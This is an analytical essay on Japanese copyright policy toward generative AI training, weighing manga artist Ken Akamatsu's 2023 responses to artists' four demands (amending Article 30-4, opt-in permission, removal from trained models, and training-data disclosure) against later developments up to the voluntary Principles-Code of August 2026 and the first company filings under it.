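Akamatsu put guidelines first because he thought an amendment to the Copyright Act would come too late for the artists who were complaining to him. In his June 2023 talk, he estimated that even if the Diet began work at once, a new rule would not arrive until "the year after next" (2025). He also doubted that two of the four changes the artists wanted would work.

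He had collected the four demands in interviews with people who want image generators regulated. They wanted the Diet to amend the proviso to specify which training it forbids, require permission before training, let artists remove their pictures from a trained model, and make developers disclose their training data.

### The artists' case

In April 2023 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that a group of creators had met a government official to ask for legal protection. *Legal Protection From Generative AI In Japan* (2023), a summary of that report by the American law firm Oblon, says the creators complained that unauthorized training was "having a negative impact" on their activities and that Article 30-4 has no procedure for getting the owner's permission in advance. Oblon adds that there were few examples of the harm the article's proviso is meant to prevent.

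Together these points make a strong case. Artists get no notice when a developer copies their work, and they cannot refuse. They usually cannot find out afterwards what the developer copied, yet the resulting model may compete with them for commissions.

Reiwa Shinsengumi, an opposition party, attacked the reasoning behind the exception. In an October 2024 reply to the Japan Actors Union, it argued that most companies collect training data in order to sell something, so the law should treat training and output as one activity. If that is right, it is misleading to say that analysis alone does not harm the copyright owner. The party cited a survey of 26,891 creators in which 93.8% were anxious about infringement and other harm from AI and 58.5% feared losing work, though these figures do not measure lost income. It wanted prompt debate on opt-outs, compensation and penalties, and warned that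 companies left to regulate themselves would put profit ahead of preventing harm.

### Amending the proviso

Akamatsu replied that it would be impractical to rewrite the proviso before clarifying what it already meant. Guidance did turn out to be faster, with the subcommittee finishing the General Understanding nine months after his talk. Some people thought even guidance went too far. A February 2024 comment from Meiji University argued that courts should interpret such a flexible provision in real disputes, and criticized the draft guidance for addressing hypothetical cases.

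But clarifying the proviso could not give artists more protection than the Diet had enacted, and the subcommittee's main text did not treat competition from style imitations as unreasonable harm. For artists who understood the proviso and thought it too weak, Akamatsu's answer only postponed the argument over changing the law.

His argument about delay is also much weaker now, because by his own estimate an amendment begun in June 2023 would have been ready in 2025. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that it contains no rules on intellectual property.

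A better argument for caution is that the technology changes quickly. At the October 2025 meeting of the government's Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, one member, Shin, who runs a company that uses AI in games, said that image models released that August and September could redraw a character consistently from a single picture. Imitators therefore no longer needed additional training, and a 2023 amendment aimed at LoRAs would already have missed some of them. This is a reason to draft an amendment broadly rather than to avoid one.

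The remaining question is mainly whose interests should give way. Shimanami, a copyright scholar at Kobe University, told Kansai Television (関西テレビ, 2026) that something must be wrong with a legal system under which creators cannot make a living, but added that excessively strong rights could kill off a useful technology.

### Permission before training

Akamatsu was hesitant about an "opt-in" system, which would require permission for training. He thought a rule for images would probably extend to text. He also thought that no other country had such a system, and that adopting one in Japan would achieve little if other countries promoted unlicensed training. He feared it would slow technical progress and leave many loopholes.

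The point about text is serious. Okazaki, a panel member who develops language models, said that they train on about 30 trillion words, and nobody could negotiate separately with the owners of so much material. But the law could treat different kinds of training differently. Okazaki also urged the panel to distinguish the imitation of anime and manga from general AI research. The Diet could, for example, require permission only for training aimed at a particular creator. That would give the artists less than they asked for, but it would not affect most text training.

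Akamatsu's claim about other countries was correct in the narrow sense that no major jurisdiction in 2023 had a general opt-in law written for AI training. But copyright normally requires permission for copying unless an exception applies, so a country can require permission without passing a special law. The United Kingdom's exception for data analysis covered only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer copying works there generally needed a licence. The European Union let owners opt out of uses other than academic research, and developers had to negotiate with those who did. In the United States, artists had sued developers that January, and it was not yet clear whether fair use covered training.

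The comparison is less favourable to his position now. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with fines for violations. In September 2026 an American federal appeals court upheld a ruling that fair use did not protect Ross Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw for an AI search service. Audiobook Fan Club's *出版とAI・著作権ニュースまとめ 2026/10/8* (2026), a Japanese digest of publishing news, describes this as the first federal appeals court decision on AI and fair use. The decision does not mean that all AI training in the United States needs permission, but developers can no longer assume they will never need it.

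Akamatsu was right that a purely Japanese rule would have limited reach, because a company could do the copying abroad. But lawmakers could set conditions for selling a model in Japan, wherever it was trained. The EU already does something similar with disclosure. Okumura, a law professor at Keio University, told the panel that Japanese companies selling general-purpose models in Europe have to follow the EU's disclosure rules.

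### Removal after training

Akamatsu said that meeting the demand to remove pictures from a trained model would be technically complex because the model does not store them as separate images. This is a good objection for a large base model, because the surest remedy is to retrain it without the disputed works, which is very expensive.

This objection to removing a work is weaker for a LoRA, the kind of model his correspondents complained about most. The maker of a LoRA trained on twenty drawings can remove one drawing and retrain cheaply.

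The objection also does not apply to an opt-out that works before training, as the EU's does, because if an owner refuses in advance, there is nothing to remove from the model. Chambers confirms that Japan still had no such opt-out in September 2026. Tamura, who sits on the expert panel, suggested a way to get close to one without amending the Act. If a standard technical signal emerged that owners could easily set and developers could easily follow, Tamura thought that ignoring it might fall under the proviso. That reading would go further than the 2024 guidance, and artists could not rely on it until a court agreed.

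### Disclosure and payment

Akamatsu supported only one demand, the disclosure of training data. He argued that people could work out fair compensation once they knew what a model had been trained on, and that soft law would achieve this sooner than legislation.

However, a list of training data would not be enough to calculate payments. Okazaki pointed out that a model may produce only a few hundred words from trillions, and that the same information often appears in several sources. A developer could disclose every work it used and still be unable to say how much each one contributed to an answer. Sadoshima, another member, proposed the opposite order, starting with a simple payment scheme and improving tracing later.

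Akamatsu's own payment scheme would have avoided the problem of tracing. He modeled it on YouTube's agreement with JASRAC, which collects royalties for Japanese songwriters and music publishers. YouTube pays JASRAC a share of its revenue, and JASRAC divides the money. Under Akamatsu's plan, AI companies would pay organizations of rights holders. He thought paying every artist directly was unworkable, so he suggested a fund to support manga, animation and illustration. He said OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft had responded positively when he asked whether they would compensate creators.

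He admitted that creators might not be satisfied with a fund. The English version of the talk lists further weaknesses: AI companies were losing money, nobody had settled how much they should pay, and young artists often belonged to no organization that could represent them. Rights holders also have less bargaining power with AI developers than with YouTube, because YouTube needs permission to play songs, while a developer who stays within Article 30-4 needs no permission to train. Okumura asked why a company would pay for something the law lets it do for free, and suggested licences that also cover output resembling the works, for which developers do need permission.

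Akamatsu's second proposal was an official LoRA for each willing artist. Users would pay to generate pictures in the artist's style, and most of the fee would go to the artist. He hoped that a convenient official version would replace unofficial ones, as iTunes, Spotify and Netflix had replaced CD copying and file sharing. He also thought such models could help artists he knew who could no longer draw because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease.

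The comparison with music is too optimistic. Record companies could sue people who shared their songs, which made the paid services more attractive. But a free LoRA that copies only an artist's style is probably lawful. Many artists may not want an official version either. A translator's note to the talk cites a survey in which 66.5% of creators refused to let their work be used for machine learning, whatever the payment. Since an imitator can now work from a single picture, demand for LoRAs of any kind may fall.

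### The Principles-Code of August 2026

The government dealt with disclosure through soft law, as Akamatsu had recommended, but it took more than three years. It published the Principles-Code, a non-binding code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI, on 25 August 2026. By his 2023 estimate, the Diet could have amended the Copyright Act sooner.

A business that accepts the Code publishes a declaration on its website and notifies the Cabinet Office. It then either complies with each item or explains why it does not. According to Chambers, the items fall under three principles:

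- **Public disclosure.** The business publishes information about its models and training data, and about its measures to protect rights, such as respecting paywalls and robots.txt and preventing infringing output.
- **Answers to rights holders.** Someone who is suing or preparing to sue for infringement can ask whether the training data included their content.
- **Answers to users.** Someone whose output resembles an existing work can ask whether the developer trained on that work.

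An answer could help an artist prove dependence. But according to the panel's August 2026 minutes (AI時代の知的財産権検討会), a business only has to check whether the data included a particular web address, not whether it included similar content. If a fan had reposted a drawing elsewhere, a search for the artist's own page could miss the copy. The Code is also unlikely to help much against individual LoRA makers. The draft the panel approved covers individuals who offer generative AI systems to the public, but someone who posts LoRAs anonymously has little reason to file a declaration.

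Businesses can withhold trade secrets and security details. They can also explain that an answer is technically impossible, although officials told the panel that cost alone would not normally be a sufficient excuse. There are no penalties, and according to the official filing form, the Cabinet Office does not check whether a company's disclosures match the Code.

Both advocates of stronger rules and AI companies criticised the Code. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it gutted and said it neglected the protection of rights. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported public scepticism about a non-binding code. In the public consultation, which drew 2,161 comments, some respondents wanted compulsory rules, or legislation if enough companies refused to comply. Eleven AI companies complained that the draft did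 not match the EU's AI Act, which has no equivalent of the duties to answer rights holders and users. Chambers also describes these duties as unique to Japan, and says the Code calls for public disclosure of some information that companies in the EU give only to regulators or business customers.

The early filings support the critics who wanted compulsory rules. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, had doubted that companies would voluntarily answer someone who was about to sue. Five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the day filing opened. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that two of them, Google and the Japanese company ABEJA, said they would not answer rights holders' queries about individual web addresses. One day's filings are a small sample, but these refusals concern the part of the Code that would help an artist most in a lawsuit. Officials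 had told the panel in August that legislation might follow if voluntary answers proved inadequate.

### Akamatsu's position since 2023

There is no clear evidence that Akamatsu has changed his view of the four demands. He does not discuss them in his later post about the Higuchi LoRA, and it is unclear whether he has commented publicly on the Principles-Code. He began his role at the Cabinet Office in September 2026, the month after the Code came out and the month before companies began filing there. Anything he says about the Code now may reflect the government's position as much as his own.
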